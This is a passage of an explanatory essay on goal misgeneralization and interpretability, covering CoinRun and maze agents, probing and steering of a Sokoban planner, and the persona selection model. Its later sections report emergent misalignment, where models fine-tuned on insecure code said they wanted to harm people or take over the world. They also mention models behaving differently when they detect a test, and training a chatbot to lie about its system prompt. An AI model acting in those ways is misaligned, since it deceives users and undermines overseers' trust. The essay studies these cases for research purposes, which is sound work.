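The blocked route showed which explanation was better because the goal and the trained habit would lead to different moves there. Watching the triangle for longer in familiar conditions would not have helped, because each move had the same probability under both explanations.

To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator has to find two features that always occurred together in training and create a situation where they don't. Everything else should stay familiar, because too many changes at once may make the system stop working, and then its behaviour fits neither explanation.

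### Moving the coin

The best-known test of this kind uses CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well trained agents handle new levels. The agent starts at the far left and earns a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level. A computer generates the levels, so engineers can train an agent on any number of them, and the agent can't succeed by memorising one route.

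The levels vary, but the coin is always at the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 of these levels, then moved the coin to random reachable places and tested the agents without further training. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent behaves competently in new conditions but its behaviour serves a different end from the one the training was meant to instil. It differs from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

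An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the test needs a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that their agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels. A script that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it wanted the coin. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In another replication, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made the coin invisible, and the agent earned almost the same reward as before. The coin may still have attracted the agents somewhat in the original experiment, where they missed it less often than an agent blind to coins would have. But Armstrong and colleagues also show their agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin clearly visible behind the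 agent.

### Four descriptions of one agent

At least four descriptions of the trained agent fit the training levels equally well. "It wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the far end" are goal-based. "It was trained to get the coin" is functional and names only what earned the reward. "It moves right and avoids obstacles" is also functional, but it describes a habit that the reward would have strengthened.

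The table compares the two explanations on the moved coin and on two tests that Langosco and colleagues did not run. In one, a barrier blocks the way to the coin, and the agent can get around it only by first going back to the left. In the other, the agent starts at the right end and the coin is at the left end.

| Description | Moved coin | Blocked path | Level that runs leftwards |
|---|---|---|---|
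| It wants the coin | Goes to the coin, turning back if necessary | Takes the detour | Goes left to the coin |
| It was trained to get the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin somehow | Gets the coin |
| It wants to reach the far end | Passes the coin and goes on to the end | Takes the detour | Goes left to the end |
| It moves right and avoids obstacles | Passes the coin and goes on to the end | Stays at the barrier | Stays at the right-hand wall |

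The result with the moved coin counts against "it wants the coin", and equally against "it was trained to get the coin" when that is used to make predictions. The second description is still true as history, since only the coin earned a reward. But predicting from it also assumes that an AI learns to pursue whatever its training rewarded, which did not happen here.

A functional explanation does better when it names the cues that training never separated from the reward. Anyone who knew how the levels were built could have listed these before the test: the coin, the wall beside it, the right-hand end of the level, and movement to the right. The list includes the cue the agent turned out to follow, and it shows that predicting what the agent will do when the coin is moved is risky. But as with the frog that snaps at flies or small dark things, it does not show which cue the agent will follow.

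There was also some reason to predict that the agent would aim to move right rather than to reach the coin. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the real target or give more frequent signs of progress. In CoinRun, nearly every step to the right is progress, but the agent reaches the coin only at the end.

### Corners, keys and a bad guide

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in an agent trained to move a mouse through a maze to cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was.

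In another of their games, the agent collects keys and uses them up opening chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still usually went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which show the keys it already holds.

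"It wants as many keys as possible" explains the agent's hoarding, but explains this last mistake, chasing pictures of keys it already has, only if the agent thinks the pictures are more keys. "It heads for things that look like keys" explains both behaviors without that assumption.

Researchers designed all these failures, but Shah and colleagues describe one that nobody planned. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it sometimes had a partner that visited them in that order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the route. At test time, the researchers replaced this partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent kept following its partner and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

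The agent received its recent rewards as input, so it had the information to notice that following its partner was losing it points. If it had been seeking reward, it should have stopped following and explored. A functional explanation based on the cue fits much better, since following the partner had always led to the right sphere. The engineers had also trained the network to predict the partner's position, which may have made the partner more prominent to it.

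Shah and colleagues also turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near one edge of the map. This failure of capability gives little evidence about what the agent was following.

### What counts as yellow

A second maze experiment shows that the cue can be hard to identify correctly. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The natural conclusion is that the agent had learned to look for yellow things.

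Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the test. The software shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem and trained over 1,000 agents in all. Most of the agents trained on a yellow line still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents preferred the line, as if they were choosing by shape.

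The agents' choices seem to depend on how they receive colours. An agent receives a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and a yellow object shows up in both the red and green grids. An agent can therefore learn to find the yellow line using the green grid alone. Given a red line and a yellow gem, that agent can barely detect the line, so it goes to the gem. If the line is green, it looks just like the line from training, so the agent goes to the line. Which grid an agent relied on varied with the random seed, the number that sets its starting weights and its sequence of training levels. When the researchers offered a red line and a green line on a black background, about half the agents went to each.

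Both "it wants yellow things" and "training taught it to go to yellow things" were therefore wrong for many of these agents. "It goes to whatever shows up in the green grid" predicts more but is still incomplete. Agents' choices between the red and green lines explained only 56% of the variation in how often they chose the gem over the red line. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

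More recent work finds that shape matters more than colour in which objects agents choose. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach either one target object or two in succession, such as a red cross or a black ring. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes it had never seen. The result need not contradict the earlier ones, because the objects and their colours were different, and the researchers attribute it partly to the type of network they used.

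The agents' choices were also fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score and took the probability of choosing A over B to be

1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted, for 90% of the remaining pairs, which object an agent would choose more often. This shows that the choices had a stable order, but a habit of approaching certain features would also produce one.

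Brown and Young also predicted these preferences from the training history alone. In their model, each feature has a value that rises when training rewards an object with that feature, and rises faster for more prominent features. As a simplified example, suppose shape has a prominence of 2 and colour has a prominence of 1. Training on a red cross splits its value between shape and colour in proportion to the squares of these numbers, 4 to 1. A blue cross then has 80% of the red cross's value and a red ring has 20%, so the agent should prefer the blue cross. This functional explanation is precise enough to predict choices between objects that never appeared in training.

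The full model, fitted only to agents with one target, also predicted the preferences of agents with two targets. Values from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, and a version of the model that used only the last stage did worse.

The cue can also appear in a complicated game where nobody built a test for it. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) found that an agent playing Minecraft, a game in which players gather wood and other materials, mistook a villager in brown clothes standing under green leaves for a tree trunk and punched it to death. We could have predicted this from the description "it punches brown upright shapes under leaves", but not from "it gathers wood".

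### How many exceptions training needs

Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents were much more likely to go for the coin if just 2% of their training levels had it in a random place. Shah and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost 20%, and those agents later found it anywhere in a level. In the cheese maze, however, the agent kept heading for the corner even when Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position, until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

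Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few exceptions may not be enough. Suppose that a share α of the training levels separates the cheese from the corner, and that going to the corner loses an amount C of reward in each. The average loss from following the wrong cue is then

α × C

If the two explanations predict different behavior on 1% of levels, and the agent loses 1 point for each mistake, it loses only 0.01 points per level on average. Training that stops short of the optimum may leave that small loss uncorrected.

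In their experiments, ordinary training kept producing the wrong behaviour until about 10% of the levels had the cheese somewhere other than the corner. The threshold was about the same in a version of the key game, and about 1% in a third game, where the cheese was usually on a dish.

Another method is to train more often on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These tend to be the levels where following the wrong cue lowers the score a lot, so the method finds the exceptions and repeats them. In the corner maze, every version of this method worked when 1% of the original levels were exceptions. The most advanced version worked in all three games even when only 1 level in 100,000 was an exception, but it needed a program that calculated the best possible score for each level. When it had to estimate that score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse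 than ordinary training in the key game.

So a few exceptions in the training record are not enough to rule out a cue as an explanation of a trained system's behavior. It also matters how common the exceptions were and how much reward the system lost by getting them wrong.

### The same questions with a different label

The same kind of test works on language models. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first trained a small model to imitate two made-up characters. Alice correctly answers multiple-choice questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses those labelled "Distribution: B", while Bob does the opposite. After this training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

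The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on questions with label A. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions but fell from 40% to zero on the same questions with label B, because the model now almost always answered as Alice.

Both "it was trained to answer questions correctly" and "it wants to answer correctly" suggest that accuracy should improve or hold steady under either label. A functional explanation that mentions the label and the earlier stage of training predicts the collapse in accuracy. The experiment shows that a model can get worse at a task while training rewards it for doing that task. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary models, because the researchers deliberately built in the connection between labels and refusals.

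### When another goal fits just as well

A defender of goal-based explanations can accept all these results and say that the researchers named the wrong goals. Perhaps the CoinRun agent wanted to reach the far end all along. The term "goal misgeneralization" seems to imply something like this, but Shah and colleagues' definition only requires behaviour to be consistent with a goal. The system need not represent that goal internally.

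Langosco and colleagues set a stricter condition, requiring the agent explanation to score better than the device explanation on Orseau and colleagues' measure. To check this definition, they generated paths in a small grid world. After the goal had moved, a path to its old position favoured the agent explanation by about 8 million to 1. But they had written the rule that produced these paths, and they did not calculate a score for the trained CoinRun agent.

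The defender is right that one set of observations can fit many goals. Amin and Singh (2016) studied this problem in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where an observer tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. In a single environment, infinitely many sets of rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. Some of the differences between them don't matter, such as whether rewards are in dollars or cents. Others do, but an observer who can freely choose further environments needs only a small number of them to resolve these differences. The observer can never rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything and merely happens to act this way, but that explanation predicts nothing.

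This result assumes that the agent behaves optimally and that the observer knows how each environment works. A trained network might not act optimally for any goal, and might not need a goal to do what it does. But the same approach can test any newly proposed goal.

Langosco and colleagues tested one rival goal this way. In training, the coin was always next to a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. They made the end wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent got there, it went through and kept moving right. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stopped or come back.

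That test does not rule out that the agent wants to get as far right as possible. This goal also fits the behavior of the agent that kept jumping against the right-hand wall. The blocked path would help to tell the two explanations apart, because an agent with this goal should take a short detour to the left if it leads further right, while an agent with only a habit of moving right should stay at the barrier. The level that runs leftwards tests instead whether the agent wants to reach whichever end is farther from its start.

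In either test, engineers would also have to rule out a lack of skill. They could briefly train a copy of the agent on levels that require moving left. If the copy learns much faster than an untrained network, the original probably had most of the skill already, and its failure to go left would count against the proposed goal. They should also repeat the test on agents trained from several random seeds, since the maze agents came to rely on different colours even when they differed only in their seed.

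## Checking both explanations against the network's internals

Engineers cannot always create a situation in which the two explanations predict different behaviour, and sometimes doing so would be dangerous. They can also examine the neural network itself, recording every number it computes and changing any of them during a run, which biologists cannot do with a brain.

Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability, though they use the name loosely. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes four uses of the word "mechanistic", two of them technical. The broader technical use covers any study of a model's internals. The narrower one requires a claim about causes, which is needed to say what a part of the model does.

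### Finding out what a part does

Researchers first divide the network into parts, which may be single units, attention heads, or directions (fixed combinations of many units' activity). They then guess what one part does, change it while the network is running, and compare the resulting behaviour with their prediction. Chen and colleagues used this method to trace sycophancy to a few early attention heads.

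The simplest change is ablation, which means switching off a part or replacing its activity with something uninformative. If this disrupts the behaviour, the behaviour depended on that part in some way. Swapping in the part's activity from a different prompt is more informative, because it can test specific predictions that ablation can't. For example, suppose a certain head is thought to carry the user's opinion, and the user has suggested answer B. If the head does carry it, copying in the head's activity from a prompt where the user suggested C should push the model towards C.

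A successful intervention on part of a network establishes that part's causal-role function, which is what it now contributes to something the whole network can do. There are several ways to get this wrong, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by comparing interpretability research with neuroscience.

Researchers can find information in a network that the network does not use. Scientists can use activity across much of a person's visual system to tell what kind of object the person is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties they do not need for their task.

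Another mistake is to assume that a part does whatever stops when it is switched off, or ablated. If researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song deteriorates and then recovers. The sudden silencing disturbs circuits further along, so it exaggerates the region's own contribution. Ablating an attention head can also understate its contribution, because later parts of the network sometimes compensate for the loss, by different amounts on different inputs.

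Hu and colleagues recommend stating exactly what operation the part is supposed to perform, then predicting which other quantities inside the network should change and which should stay the same. They also warn that the results of swapping can depend on how researchers alter the input and measure the effect.

### Where a part came from

None of these experiments shows why the part is there. Naomi Saphra makes this point in her 2023 Gradient essay *Interpretability Creationism*, where she criticises researchers for studying only the finished network. Her title refers to how people explained animals before Darwin. Europeans once thought that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was being hospitable to a guest. Without knowing the cuckoo's evolutionary history, they could not easily see that the cuckoo was tricking the bird.

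A part of a network may be a leftover, like the human tailbone, that was useful only early in training, or it may be a side effect that never helped. Such parts can look meaningful, and interventions do not always show that they are useless. Altering a network puts it in a state that never occurred in training, and that alone may make it behave erratically.

Saphra describes guarding against this in her own research. Her group repeatedly trained text classifiers from different random seeds, and the resulting models fell into clusters that generalised differently. The clusters looked like different final solutions, but one might have been an earlier stage of the other, containing the slower runs. To check, the group examined copies saved during training. Models at the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, though some others moved to the better cluster.

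She grants that some claims need no history, such as the claim that a certain unit responds to a certain property. A claim about selected-effect function does need history, because it is about whether training kept the part for its effects. An investigator could ablate the part in each saved copy and see whether the loss of reward grows as the part develops. A more direct check would be to damage the part and resume training. If training restores the part, that is good evidence that training keeps it for its effects, though training might instead build a substitute elsewhere.

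### A mouse that turns towards nearby cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained several versions of their maze agent, varying the size of the top right region where the cheese could appear. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a version trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5 by 5 block of squares. When the cheese is outside that block, this agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes carries on towards the corner.

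The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. If the agent wants the cheese, it should always reach it, and that prediction was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical formula was right in 82.4% of mazes not used to fit it. The formula used three distances: the steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner.

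The straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the agent's choice even after the researchers had allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it. This is hard to reconcile with an agent that weighs up the trip. If cheese just behind a wall is thirty steps away, only the thirty steps should matter to such an agent. The agent seems to respond instead to how close the cheese looks.

About halfway through the network, the activity forms 128 grids called channels, each a coarse map of the maze. In 11 of these, the researchers saw high values wherever the cheese was. To test whether the network used them, they replaced these channels' activity in 200 mazes with activity from other mazes. The agent's most probable move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the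 agent's choice mainly by carrying the position of the cheese.

The researchers then set one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network to a high value by hand. This often made the agent ignore the real cheese and go to the part of the maze corresponding to that number. The edit worked less well for places far from the agent's usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than any edit did, so other parts of the network must respond to cheese too.

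Redirecting the agent does not by itself favour either explanation, because a person who wants cheese will also go to the wrong place if misled about where it is. The influence of straight-line distance is better evidence for a trained response. Another experiment also supports that explanation. The researchers calculated the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, often as if it could not see any, but adding it did not make the agent keener. If the difference measured how much the agent wanted cheese, we would expect both changes to have an effect.

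Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues "multiple context-dependent goals", using "goal" for whatever place the agent heads for. Nothing they found requires the network to work out where its moves will lead. Two habits, heading for the top right and turning towards cheese that looks close, would also explain the results. These habits would have earned the agent its reward in training, where the cheese was always near the top-right corner.

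### A box-pusher that plans its route

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. The network's designers gave it no model of the rules to plan with, but it repeats its calculation three times before each move.

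The researchers would call this planning only if the network forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They looked for the sequences with probes, which are small separate classifiers trained to read one fact from a network's activity. For each square of the board, their probe took the 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds for that square and predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own path.

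These probes did far better than ones that received only the board. Each had just 160 adjustable numbers, so they had little capacity to solve the puzzle themselves. Their combined readings usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the network first marks a short route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the readings became more accurate as the network kept calculating.

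But a set of habits would also make the agent's future moves predictable, so the researchers needed to show that the plans affect what it does. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. Then they edited the plan by changing the activity at chosen squares:

g ← g + w

Here g is the 32 numbers for a square and w is the vector that the probe associates with a particular answer. They added the vector for "never" along the short route, and the vector for the direction leading into the long route at its start. As a control, they repeated the edit with vectors from untrained probes. The ranges below cover edits to each of the network's three layers.

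| What the edit changed | Agent solved the level by the long route | Same edit with directions from untrained probes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The route of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

In the maze, the researchers had edited a record of an object's location. In Sokoban, they edited a record of what the agent was going to do later, and its behaviour changed to match. This favours the goal-based explanation, because a habit triggered by the current position would not require a record of later moves.

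Evidence from the network's training also supports this reading. Bush and colleagues examined copies saved after every million steps of early training. The better the probes could read plans from a copy, the more extra levels that copy solved when given time to think. This is only a correlation, but it is the sort of evidence Saphra asks for.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of how a Sokoban-playing network plans in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Connections between the channels that hold the plan encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a model of the game. Obstacles put negative values into the plan. These spread backwards along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can develop.

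If the agent plans, it should cope with some changes it never met in training. Bush and colleagues show examples of it adapting its plans in levels with extra boxes or with walls that appear or disappear. We would have no reason to expect this if we described the agent only by a list of trained responses. But the experiments do not identify the agent's goal precisely, because getting every box onto a target also finishes the level, and a planner could be aiming at either.

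### Finding any algorithm in any network

Both studies matched activity in a network to a term in a simpler description, such as "where the cheese is" or "where this box will go". Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a match holds. Researchers write the simpler description as an algorithm and choose a mapping between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

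Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of shapes and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm checks whether the shapes in each pair match, then compares the two results.

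In a small hand-built network, two units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where the numbers x₁ and x₂ stand for the first two shapes. The units have equal activity exactly when the shapes match, so together they correspond to the result of the first check. Suppose the first pair matches and the second does not, so the right answer is no. Researchers can replace the two units' activity with their activity from a run in which the first pair did not match. Under the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the answer should change to yes. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

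The parts of an algorithm rarely correspond to separate groups of units in a trained network. In one network that had learned the task, researchers could match the algorithm to the units' activity only after rotating it, which means replacing the units' values with fixed weighted sums of them. But once we allow rotations, we have to decide which other mappings to allow.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task if there is no limit on the mapping between them. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that the network is large enough, that each layer preserves all information about the input, and that each layer's activity could still lead to any output. Roughly, the mapping can then identify the input from the activity, run the algorithm itself, and choose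 new activity that produces the required answer.

They also showed that researchers can find such mappings in practice. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a flexible enough mapping, an algorithm for this task reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models whose weights were still random and which could not do the task at all.

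This makes it hard to tell a habit from a goal. If the two explanations predict the same behaviour, they are two algorithms for the same task, and an investigator who can choose any mapping could find either one in the network. McGregor and colleagues' theorem raises the same problem for behavioural evidence, because an observer who can choose any goal and any beliefs can make every system look optimal.

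Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem, and even accept that the network implements all of these algorithms in a minimal sense. But they argue that a good explanation must also generalise, so that we can use it to predict what the system will do with inputs nobody has tried. If a child solves the shape task by the algorithm above, we would expect the child to succeed with arrows pointing up and down. A mapping that only memorises cases doesn't let us make such predictions. Sutter and colleagues fitted a mapping on sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with different names.

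However, the new inputs must differ enough from the original data. The mappings worked on new sentences as long as the names were familiar, so holding out some of the original data is too easy a test.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used a model's internal variables to predict when it would make mistakes. In one task, the model had to judge whether a price lay between two limits. They located the variables using ordinary prompts and a linear mapping. They then changed an irrelevant detail, such as replacing dollars with lira, which made the model less accurate. For each new prompt, they copied a variable's value into runs on familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly. If those runs gave the same answer as the model had given to the new prompt, the model had probably computed the variable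 properly, and they predicted that its answer was right.

Over five tasks, this predicted mistakes under changed conditions better than the model's own confidence did, and better than probes chosen without regard to causes. The average score was 13.84% higher than with earlier methods. (The score, called AUC-ROC, is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one.)

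Simple mappings also deserve more trust, because they are less able to do the computation themselves. In the sentence task, a linear mapping's accuracy rose roughly as the model improved during training, while a flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear mappings. Some small networks store information in non-linear ways, which a rule allowing only linear mappings would miss.

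### Reading beliefs and desires

Some philosophers hope to find beliefs and goals in a network, as well as algorithms. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes explaining AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that something is true or wanting it to become true. Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists these attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement that a certain queen move would probably win, then the goal of making that move.

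Knowing which concepts are active would not be enough for this, because a system that represents an earthquake might believe one has happened or want to cause one. Chalmers suggests working out what a state represents from the information it carries about the world and from how the system uses it. The Sokoban agent's plans fit both criteria well, since they predict its actions and influence them.

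Current methods are much better at finding beliefs than goals. Researchers can train a probe for beliefs about a board game because they know where the pieces are. They have no comparable list of a model's true goals, and Chalmers acknowledges that probing does not obviously extend to goals. He also discusses a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is being sycophantic, and points out that it looks more like a disposition or a character trait than a goal. If so, it fits the functional explanation of sycophancy at least as well as the goal-based one.

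In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that internal evidence cannot identify beliefs and desires unless it is grounded in behaviour. They distinguish believing something from merely accepting it for some purpose, as a lawyer may accept throughout a trial that a client is innocent. Either state could guide what a model says, fit with its other states and appear across many topics, so a probe would probably not tell them apart. Behaviour can distinguish them because beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. An investigator therefore has to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see what the model does.

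They borrow a comparison from neuroscience to say that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather alone. One first has to see birds fly and then ask what feathers contribute. Likewise, they want researchers to study how language models behave across many kinds of conversation, with different prompts and tools, before looking for the mechanism behind that behavior. They think this could answer many of the most pressing questions about these models without settling whether the models have beliefs.

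They seem right to start with behaviour. The Sokoban probes depended on it, since the researchers had to watch whole games to find out what the correct readings were. Behaviour alone is less adequate when a model acts differently because it has detected a test, a possibility that Friedman and Duede mention. Chalmers concedes that algorithmic explanations often predict better than explanations based on beliefs and desires. He values the latter because they are easier to understand and capture general patterns that a list of computations would miss.

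Researchers can also combine the two approaches. If a model's answer changes when the stakes rise, they could check whether the internal state they took for a belief has changed too. If only the answer changed, the model may still hold the belief but be choosing not to express it.

### When both explanations fit the behaviour

The agent that runs past the coin may want to reach the far end or may only have a habit of moving right. Evidence from inside the network could tell these explanations apart even in ordinary levels, where both predict the same moves, because only the first requires the agent to work out where its moves will lead.

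To distinguish the two explanations, researchers should look for activity in the network that predicts the agent's route far beyond its next jump, where the same prediction is harder to make from the picture on the screen. If they find some, they should edit it so that the later part of the route changes, and check whether the agent's earlier moves change to suit. If the moves do change, that would favour the goal-based explanation, as it did in Sokoban. Editing the position of an obstacle inside the network would not do this, because the agent would probably jump at the wrong moment under either explanation.

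A negative result would be weaker evidence for the habit. Mini and colleagues knew that they had missed some of the parts that respond to cheese, and a plan could similarly be stored in a form that the probes cannot read. It would be more convincing to find the habit's own mechanism, such as a few connections that turn the sight of open ground into a move to the right, and to show that ablating them stops the agent from moving right without affecting its jumping.

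As with the behavioural tests, researchers should repeat the experiment on agents trained from other random seeds. Hu and colleagues report that networks can use much the same algorithm even when different components carry it out. If one agent plans and another does not, the explanation applies only to the individual agent, not to every agent trained that way.

Even a clear plan could leave the goal uncertain, since a route that ends at the right-hand wall fits both "reach the far end" and "get as far right as possible". In the level that runs leftwards, researchers could read the planned route before the agent moves, then check their reading against the route it takes.

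## Explaining assistants that were trained to play a character

The agents in the mazes and puzzles started from random weights, so whatever they pursued came from their training in those games. But before developers reward any of a chatbot's answers, its network learns to continue a huge amount of text by and about people, most of whom had goals. When a chatbot seems to have a goal, the goal could therefore belong to the network or to a character whose words the network is producing.

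In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a way of explaining chatbots that keeps these two separate. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and say that others proposed the main idea before them.

### A network that predicts and a character with goals

Pre-training, in which a network learns to predict the next word, teaches it to simulate many characters, or personas. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, the network needs some model of what David knows and wants. Post-training then uses dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant to make some of the Assistant's replies more probable and others less. According to the persona selection model, this mainly refines what kind of character the Assistant is.

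The persona selection model gives a functional explanation of the network, which developers trained to predict text, and a goal-based explanation of the Assistant, which has traits, beliefs and aims. Anthropic's short summary, *The persona selection model*, compares discussing the Assistant's psychology to discussing the psychology of Hamlet, another fictional character.

Confusing the two can lead to bad predictions. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that post-training encouraged this goal. The network probably completed the phrase with a typical secret for an AI character. Someone who took the reply as a confession would expect Claude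 to pursue paperclips elsewhere, but the reply isn't good evidence that it would.

Under the persona model, some mistakes come from the network rather than the character. Chatbots that can do advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, a mistake few knowledgeable characters would make. Marks and colleagues compare this to a novel in which a scientist gets the boiling point of water wrong because the author doesn't know it. For such errors, a functional explanation like the one McCoy and colleagues gave for GPT-4's trouble with ciphers is more useful than one about the Assistant. But attributing errors to the network also makes the persona model too easy to defend, because people can blame the network for anything out of character unless they have first tested what the network can do.

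### What sort of character would say this?

The persona model includes a rule for predicting generalization. If training makes answer y more probable after prompt x, ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. The formal statement in *the persona selection model* treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. In the notation of Bayes' rule,

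P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) × P(y | x, character)

The rule can distinguish between two kinds of training that look equally good when judged by behaviour alone. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to keep secret its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation starts. The developer could reward either "I don't know" or "I can't say" when a user asks about the prompt. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so the rule predicts that rewarding it will make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

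The behavioral selection model, by contrast, focuses on which motivations would earn the most reward. The persona rule adds that the network starts with characters learned from its training text, and that these influence which motivations are likely to appear first.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known result that the rule explains. They took finished language models and trained them further, or fine-tuned them, on requests for code paired with answers that contained security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began giving hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying they wanted to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. On eight selected open-ended questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original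 GPT-4o gave none.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts two controls that matter for the explanation. The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on insecure code that the prompts framed as educational.

The trained behaviour alone would have been a reason to expect more insecure code, and perhaps careless work on similar tasks, but not hostility towards people. It also gives no reason for the educational framing to matter, because the model learned to produce insecure code with or without it.

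The persona rule does better on both points. Suppose the network initially favours an honest engineer over a saboteur by 99 to 1, and that an honest engineer leaves an unrequested security hole in 5% of answers while a saboteur does so in 50%. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of a saboteur by 10, so after three the saboteur is ahead by about 10 to 1. If the user asked for a hole to show to a class, both characters would supply one, and the odds would stay at 99 to 1 however many examples followed.

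Taken literally, this calculation implies that after thousands of examples GPT-4o should almost certainly be playing the saboteur, yet it gave mostly harmless answers. One reason may be that an incompetent programmer also leaves security holes in code, without meaning any harm. Marks and colleagues themselves think it is too strong to claim that fine-tuning is only updating on evidence. So the rule predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

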